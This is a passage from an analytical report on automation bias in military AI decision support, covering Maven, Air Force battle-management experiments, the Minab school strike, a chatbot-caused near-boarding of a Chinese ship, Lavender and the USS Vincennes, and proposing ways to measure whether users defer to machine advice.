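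Experience therefore seems to make people less likely to follow a machine too readily, at least when the advice is a number and concerns their own field, but more likely to trust it too little. The executives who used ChatGPT show that this protection has limits. They were experienced managers, but few people of any rank can predict a share price a month ahead, and the chatbot gave reasons as well as a figure. Neither the Dutch civil servants nor the members of the public showed automation bias, so rank made no visible difference there.

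Experience of making many similar judgements and learning how they turned out probably matters more than rank. A general who spent years moving supplies may be well placed to reject a bad logistics plan. But the same general has no comparable experience of predicting whether a foreign government will back down, and decades of success in other matters could make it harder to notice the difference.

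## What exercises and wartime use have measured

Armed forces are better placed than university researchers to find out how commanders use machine advice, because they hold large exercises with serving officers and real software, and the United States has now used that software in a major war. Their published results mostly cover speed, staffing and the number of targets or options. When they report on quality, they usually assess the software's suggestions, and hardly ever whether people could tell the good ones from the bad.

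### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known staffing figure comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that first used the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq War. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise in June 2023.

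A hundredfold reduction in staff would be remarkable even if the comparison is loose, as it probably is. Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets handled per day, time per target or something else. The Iraq cell worked against a real enemy, while the corps began with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. The staffing figure also doesn't show which work disappeared. The corps lost nothing of value if the software replaced people who carried data between computers, but it lost a safeguard if some of those 2,000 people used to question doubtful targets.

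Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people split the work equally, with one person per decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Although the goal is high-quality decisions, General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps and later led US Central Command, judged progress by how efficient targeting became. That measure helps avoid building software nobody uses, but it gives a team little reason to count the bad recommendations it approved.

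Exercises would be a good place to count them, because the organisers know which targets are genuine. The nearest thing to such evidence is an anecdote in Probasco's report, in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Those soldiers were clearly not deferring to the machine, but they were testing it in 90-day cycles with developers close at hand, unlike staff at a headquarters who receive a finished product.

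### NATO's 550 users

NATO's version of Maven reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. NATO's military headquarters announced this on 30 June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). The milestone means that the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command. A separate security accreditation allows staff to use it on classified networks. Neither the milestone nor the accreditation is a test of how well people judge the system's output.

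More than 10,000 people now have access to Maven, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports that "nearly 550" staff at the centre used it to help run that exercise in May 2026. About 8,000 people took part, and NATO's operational headquarters used Maven to follow events and make decisions. The centre's commander said the exercise tested Maven's ability to automate the script and the enemy's responses. Because the 550 were exercise staff, the figure doesn't measure how many commanders relied on Maven's advice, or how wisely they did so.

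An earlier exercise, STEADFAST DUEL in October 2025, came closer to the question. More than 7,000 people took part, and NATO experimented with a command system that used language models. Kucukaksoy and Lester (2025) write in *STEADFAST DUEL 2025* that observers evaluated how new technology could improve decision speed, situational awareness and coordination, but the paper gives no results. NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency, credits Maven with "smarter decision support" in the same exercise without explaining how anyone measured it.

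NATO also hopes to use AI to assess exercises. NTSA, a trade association for military training and simulation, reports that it takes 200 to 250 people to assess an exercise like STEADFAST DETERRENCE after it ends, and that AI could sharply reduce that number. These assessors are among the people best placed to judge whether commanders decided well, and if software takes over much of their work, NATO will rely on AI to evaluate decisions its officers made with AI support.

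### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than anyone else. Since April 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and military programmers build AI tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign their tasks, try the tools in simulated combat. In May 2026 a larger version called MASH combined several tools.

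| Experiment | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | 7 times faster | 3 times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 16 to 400 times faster, depending on the account | 30 times as many | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Up to 90% faster | No figure | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
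| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | No figure | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In the first experiment, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. With AI, the teams dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, so valid solutions per problem rose by half. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the AI scenario always came second.

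The speed figures for DASH 2 vary because officials timed different things. Major General Robert Claude said that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software finished 120 times faster and was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the improvement at "sixteen-fold" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

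None of these accounts includes the time people took to check the plans. At two minutes per plan, a battle manager would need 20 minutes to check all ten, longer than the staff took to write three plans of their own. The large gain in speed therefore depends on users checking only a few plans or checking them very quickly.

Claude told reporters that some of the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. A tired officer could easily miss a mistake like that, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target would all look reasonable.

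The official account was more positive. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and the Air Force said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Out of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at the 70 percent rate, and 600 would still be invalid at 90 percent.

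The software ranks the 6,000 options, so nobody has to read them all. A commander needs to know how often the top-ranked options are sound, and how often the battle managers noticed when they weren't. The Air Force has published neither figure. It did find that the tools often included reasons with their rankings and that this made battle managers more confident, but that confidence is useful only if it is lower when the reasons are bad.

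*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people in DASH 3 took about 19 minutes to generate plans, and that 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent for the best AI tool. That tool was picked from seven after the event, so its score overstates how well a typical tool would perform. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other six teams' tools.

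The task was also unusually hard for the human participants. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the Air Force deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and allowed them an hour. They had to remember about 20 pages of new material. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. By contrast, the company behind the winning tool had reworked every spreadsheet and all the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

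Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved cloud, but the DASH simulations did not fully include weather. In DASH 3, staff added weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent score is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to allow for the kind of problem Claude described.

Even so, a tool that good would leave its users little room to improve its results. A user who caught half of its bad plans would raise its accuracy only by rejecting fewer than about one in 65 of its good ones, according to the earlier formula for when interventions help. The participants had just produced more bad plans than good, so they might well have rejected too many good ones. On unfamiliar problems like these, a commander who often overruled the tool would probably do worse than one who deferred to it. However, the DASH 3 results compare people's plans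 with the machine's. They don't include a score for people choosing among the machine's plans, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tool.

Henley reports that participants began DASH 3 sceptical and that their trust "steadily increased". One lieutenant said that some of the tools' output amounted to "80% solutions" and that this had raised her trust. Treating an 80 percent solution as a starting point is sensible. But the Air Force presents growing trust as a success in itself, when trust should have grown more for the tool that scored 97 percent than for tools that scored lower. Distrust can also be mistaken. The War Zone mentions an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

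The 2026 experiments have so far produced less public data. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, a captain who took part in MASH says his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for a task one week, but with the tool had time for five or six such tasks the next week. An Air Force researcher describes a "remarkable increase" in the quality and number of plans but gives no figures. Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterwards that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that scored each trial of the July experiment as it happened, but gives none of the scores.

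### A thousand targets in a day

The largest figures come from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said the military used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said humans make the final decisions on strikes.

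A simple calculation suggests why people doubt how much review those decisions involved. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 person-hours.

| Period | Targets struck | Time per target for one reviewer working day and night | Person-hours at ten minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 167 |
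| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 173 seconds | 333 |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 253 seconds | 2,167 |

We cannot tell from these numbers how long anyone spent on a real target. Central Command has many officers who can work at the same time, and 21 people could supply 167 hours in one eight-hour shift. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each needed ten minutes per target, the total would be 500 person-hours, which is still possible for a large headquarters. Reviewers also spend more time on some targets than on others, perhaps an hour on a bunker beneath a city and very little on a radar in the desert.

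Much of the review may also have happened before the war. Armies prepare lists of fixed targets in advance, so officers could have examined a missile base months earlier and needed only to confirm the order on the day. American forces carried out very large attacks before they had these tools. Cooper called the opening of the Iran campaign nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003, which implies that human staffs with older software had handled about half as much.

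Decisions may therefore be more hurried later in a conflict than on the first day. A former senior military official told Washington Technology, in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces are running through their prepared list of targets and commanders start to demand more. The official said the question then becomes "how fast can you generate targets?" If Stanley's and the White House's totals are comparable, American forces struck about 11,000 targets over the 34 days after the first four, or roughly 320 a day. That is a third of the first day's rate, but officers would have had less time to examine each new target before someone wanted to strike it.

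Review time would be an imperfect measure even if Central Command published it. An officer could study a target for ten minutes and still wrongly approve a strike because the record was out of date, as investigators suspect happened with the school in Minab. A specialist who had watched a site for a year might need only 30 seconds to assess it properly.

The volume could also reflect better information. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because there were too few analysts to process it. If AI let analysts use that material, a longer target list could rest on stronger evidence than earlier, shorter lists, but the number of strikes does not show whether this happened.

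### Little monitoring of the users

In March 2026 Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even to monitor how the tools affected them. A former official who had worked on using AI in combat said "maybe that hasn't been put in place" because of the hurry to deploy the models.

That is a guarded remark from one unnamed former official, and the Pentagon could be monitoring its users in secret. But the companies that supply the models don't seem to know much either. Anthropic officials said that they had no way of knowing how the military was using their model, and learned only afterwards that it had helped to plan the raid on Venezuela in January. One of the company's main worries was that it had not validated the model for compiling lists of targets. The former official guessed that such companies had at most one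 or two people on site to help users. So officers were using the model without knowing how it tended to fail, and the company, which did know, didn't know what they were asking it to do.

Some senior people see the danger. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on new technology, said that as you use AI more, you will "use your brain in a different way" and must stay able to criticise what it shows you. In the American military, the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing has researchers who could study this. The wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the DASH experiments. Its public findings concern faster decisions and lighter mental workload, and the experiments lasted only two weeks, too short to see whether a user's own skill fades.

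### What would reveal deference

The most useful missing figures are how often users reject good advice and how often they reject bad advice. A single override rate can be the same for a headquarters that catches errors and one that rejects advice at random, as with the two commanders who each accepted 80 of 100 recommendations.

Separate counts require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. Exercise organisers can ensure this by planting known errors, but they need a fair number of them. A headquarters that caught all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14 percent of similar errors, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it caught 100 out of 100, that limit would fall to about 3 percent.

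| What to record | What would suggest over-trust |
|---|---|
| Rejections of good and bad advice, counted separately | Users reject bad advice hardly more often than good |
| Responses to errors that organisers have planted | Users approve many of them |
| Real threats that the software fails to flag | Users find fewer than similar staff working without the software |
| Time spent on the original video, report or map record | Users approve targets that nobody has traced to a source |
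| Users' own answers before and after they see the advice | Users often switch from a right answer to a wrong one |

Time spent on source records is the easiest of these measures to collect during a war, because software can log when a user opens a file. But the log is easy to misread. An officer can open a video without watching it, and if commanders began to rank their staff by the number of files opened, staff would open files just to raise their count. The log is more informative when some recommendations contain planted errors, because users who are really checking should usually spend longer on a recommendation that doesn't match its source.

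The Air Force could produce the first of these measures with relatively little extra work. It already marks the plans in its experiments as valid or invalid, so it would only need to record which ones the battle managers accepted and publish the acceptance rates for valid and invalid plans.

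## Failures blamed on over-trust

No armed force has published such acceptance rates, so most public argument about over-trust concerns a handful of failures. Klare writes that critics of the air war on Iran claimed overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. But an AI system can contribute to a disaster without anyone having trusted it too much.

In some failures, the data are wrong and the user has no way to find out. In others, commanders choose a bad rule, such as a low standard of proof, and their staff follow it faithfully. Deference is a narrower failing, in which someone who could have caught an error lets it through because a system proposed the action or raised no alarm. One disaster can involve all three, but training officers to question the system's output would address only deference.

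### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the complex had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had its own website.

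Accounts of the death toll differ. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168, and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also cited "a reported 168" in a March statement (OHCHR, 2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the figure at 175 or more. Four months after the strike there was still no final accounting, according to an Associated Press reconstruction also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

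An American intelligence analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The New York Times (2026) suggests the entry was neglected partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

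The imagery behind the target was reportedly seven years old, but a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. If the military's image was about as sharp, anyone who studied it could have recognised a school, but a reviewer who saw the label "military" had little reason to study it.

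#### What Maven did

Most of what is public about Maven's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which cites people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. 凤凰网 adds that some of these staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.

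That expectation is the best evidence of deference in the case. If the account is right, staff made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If software flags 40 of them, only ten of the remaining 960 are out of date, or about 1 percent, so a user has some reason to trust an unflagged record. If the software doesn't check the age of records at all, 5 percent of unflagged records are out of date. An unflagged record looks the same to the user in both cases. Palantir has since added such a check, which suggests that Maven lacked an adequate one in February.

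Maven apparently listed the site because the database labeled it as military, so its recommendation added no evidence beyond the old record.

Accounts disagree about whether a language model was involved. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Nobody has publicly shown that a language model handled the Minab record.

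#### The case for human error

The main rival explanation appeared in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which was based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and would have removed a site they knew to be a school.

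People would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it isn't clear whether anyone asked for one. Albergotti argues that more use of AI might have saved the school, since software can compare many images and even an internet search would have found it.

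American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it vetted them in this way. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying specialism after two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

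The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who specialise in preventing civilian deaths. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, that the department's civilian-harm staff fell by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site. Central Command's one remaining specialist could have examined very few of the roughly 1,000 targets to be struck on the first day, even if that person distrusted the software.

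The two explanations conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the record and failed to correct it, and a headquarters working entirely on paper could have bombed the school from the same list. Maven could still have made the bombing more likely. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and somebody might have used those hours to open the file and look at the picture. But earlier reviewers had looked at the building without correcting its entry, so the extra time might well have made no difference.

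The evidence for deference is also second-hand. Unnamed people described an unpublished review, and "some staff" could mean a few officers or dozens. It isn't public whether any of them handled the Minab target. Everyone who has spoken also has an interest to protect. Palantir has a product to sell, and commanders at Central Command approved the strike. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, but Central Command has withheld it. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections.

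#### The UN's findings and the final decision

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and finding "recklessness". This means that American forces meant to hit the building without having done enough to find out what it was, not that they knew it was a school.

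Press accounts differ on the crime. Gulf News and Anzalone quote a finding that the attack was indiscriminate, while EconoTimes quotes a finding that it was directed at a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

These legal findings concern a duty to verify targets, which applies whether a clerk or software draws up the list. They support the view that American procedures were inadequate, but they don't show that anyone deferred to Maven.

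David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a human had made the final call. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, which describes Maven as informing a human decision. But his assessment doesn't establish whether the person who decided had the time and information to refuse. Witnesses had told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

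### The Chinese ship

During the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September 2026, citing four unnamed people. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary.

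An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that nuclear components were on board. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation.

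It isn't known what made officials check the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that a Special Operations Command analyst found that AI had generated the report, while in the other accounts an analyst from that command wrote it and unnamed officials found the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the mistake came to light. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before an armed boarding, a safeguard caught the error, though very late, but if one of them just happened to be curious, it was caught by luck.

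The analyst's behaviour is stronger evidence of deference than any public information about Minab. The analyst asked a question about specific intelligence, received an alarming answer and passed it on without noticing that it was false. Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias.

The commanders made a different mistake by relying on a colleague's report that was in the usual format. They may not have known that a chatbot had contributed to it. Knowing this might have made them warier, as it did the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments. By reformatting the chatbot's answer, the analyst removed the cue that could have made them cautious.

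The claim also deserved a careful check because it was so unusual. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot correctly flags nine out of ten of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other ships. If it examined every ship, only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. If analysts asked only about ships already under strong suspicion, and one in 100 of those carried such components, about 90 percent would be correct. A commander therefore needs to know why the ship was being examined, which a polished report can omit.

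Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming centre at Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts less of the blame on the technology. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. Such officers don't tell their colleagues how uncertain a source is, and may never ask where the data came from. No chatbot was involved when the claims about Iraqi weapons laboratories passed through the system in 2003. But Schneider thinks AI makes the problem worse, because it makes officers more confident while hiding where the data came from.

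Much of the story remains unconfirmed. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), where it was going. A single source described the report as "entirely false", and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them. They gave no number, so it is unclear how common such errors are.

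### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man. Keating cites the magazine's claim that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", although the system made errors as much as 10 percent of the time.

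The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' and the military's accounts can't both be complete, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system or its logs.

Even if the officers are right, deference explains only part of what happened. They told Abraham that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army accepted that error rate and allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. An officer who gave each name 20 seconds was doing roughly what the army asked of him. He lacked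 the time and authority to judge effectively, and more scepticism about Lavender would not have given him either.

The accepted error rate of 10 percent, applied to a list of 37,000 people, would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 names, the margin of error would put that number between about 2,400 and 5,000. Checking whether a target was male would have caught almost none of these errors, because it could remove only the women. One of Abraham's sources said the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold for calling someone a Hamas operative.

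One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He may have been right that a grieving soldier would judge worse. That is a reason to rely on the system, but it could also lead people to stop questioning it.

Later reporting drew attention to the Israeli military's rules. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Washington Post reported the same month that the army had cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said it continued to follow the law.

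A simple example shows how much such rules can matter. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes from a list on which ten names are wrong, and each strike kills the person named and two bystanders. The strikes kill 200 bystanders and the ten people wrongly listed, or 210 civilians in all. Perfect review of the names would cancel ten strikes and save 30 civilians. A rule that cut bystander deaths from two per strike to one would save 100, even if officers still approved every name the system gave them.

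### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. Aegis also recorded its measurements, so the Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare them with what the crew had said. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Minab, the Chinese ship or Lavender.

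The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The plane was transmitting a civilian identification code and climbing steadily along a commercial route, and Aegis recorded all of this correctly. But a crew member reported a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, had only a few minutes to decide. After his crew radioed repeated warnings and received no answer, he fired two missiles.

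Fogarty's report concluded that Aegis had performed well. It said that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once the crew believed that a fighter was attacking, they seem to have interpreted new information to fit that belief. Greater reliance on the system's measurements would probably have saved the airliner, so this failure was closer to under-trust than to over-trust.

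The political scientist P. W. Singer read the case differently in *Wired for War* (2009). He wrote that the display marked the airliner as an assumed enemy and that nobody in the crew was willing to challenge the computer. According to the Navy, however, the crew had supplied the mistaken identification themselves. If both accounts are right, the crew trusted a symbol that reflected their own error and overlooked the system's correct altitude figures, which were available at the same time.

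The display design made this easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, a crew member had to compare successive altitude figures on a small display in the middle of a gun battle. The false F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner had moved on.

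Rogers also relied on what his crew told him, as senior officers usually must, rather than reviewing the altitude figures himself and rejecting them. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and also tracking the aircraft, judged that it was not a threat. The evidence available that morning therefore allowed a correct decision, though Carlson's ship, unlike Rogers's, was not exchanging fire with gunboats.

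### What cases can and cannot establish

One way to separate bad data, bad rules and deference is to ask which change would probably have prevented the harm.

| Case | Correct data | A stricter rule | A user more sceptical of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Yes, since lawyers would have removed a known school | Probably, if it required a fresh look at every site | Perhaps, given time to open the file |
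| Chinese ship | Unclear, because the original intelligence may have been sound | Probably, if it required a second source | Yes, if the analyst had checked the answer |
| Lavender, if the officers are right | Partly, by removing the wrong names | Yes, especially a lower limit on civilian deaths | Hardly, without more time and authority |
| USS Vincennes | No, since Aegis already had it right | Perhaps, if it required a check of the altitude trend | No, and it could have made the error more likely |

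The ship case is the only one in which extra scepticism would clearly have helped, and also the only one in which nobody died. The entries for Minab could change if the Pentagon publishes its review.

A single well-documented case can prove that a particular kind of failure is possible. If CNN's sources are right, the episode with the ship shows that a chatbot's mistake can get as far as an armed operation. Cases also reveal details that an experimenter might not think to test, such as how a standard report format affects a commander's suspicions.

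But cases can't show how common a failure is. The school was one of about 1,000 targets on the first day, and the public doesn't know how many of the others were mistakes or how many wrong recommendations the staff rejected. A headquarters that caught 99 of 100 bad recommendations would have bombed one wrong building, and so would a headquarters that received only one bad recommendation and approved it. A reporter at the site couldn't tell which had happened, even though the first staff would be excellent at catching errors and the second might be approving everything.

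The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists investigate failures that kill children or nearly start wars. They rarely report on a commander who ignores a correct warning about a supply shortage or dismisses a good plan because software wrote it. Under-trust is therefore likely to be more common than the famous failures suggest.

Even famous cases support opposite conclusions about whether to trust a machine. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the computerised warning was false. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war. The crew of the Vincennes, however, killed 290 people after misreading or ignoring their system. Commanders could not learn from more such cases how often to override a machine.

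A failure blamed on over-trust in AI can't show that people working alone would have done better. In May 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had used a faulty method to locate it. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to warn others, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have stopped the strike.

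## Measures to keep the user's judgement effective

The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target was right, but the doubt never reached anyone who could cancel the strike. Making people more sceptical is therefore only part of the remedy for over-trust. They also need something to check the advice against, and the time and authority to act on what they find.

Most of the evidence about remedies comes from medicine and online experiments. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from the previous ten years, with a total of 19,774 participants. It concludes that explaining the AI's advice often fails to improve accuracy, and that getting users to check the advice themselves is more promising. Few of the studies involved leaders. In one that did, AI advice improved the investment decisions of 150 senior executives but also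 led them to overestimate the AI's reliability.

Results from online participants may not carry over to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were trying to finish as many tasks as possible and had no stake in the answers. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. A measure that works by slowing down careless users may therefore help careful officers much less.

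### Dates and sources on the display

A display can show where each item came from, when someone collected it and who last checked it. The date alone is useful because records go out of date. If 4 percent of buildings of some type change use each year, a record that was correct ten years ago has only about a 66 percent chance of still being correct (0.96 to the tenth power). Software can also trace each item back to its origin and mark the panels that repeat the same record.

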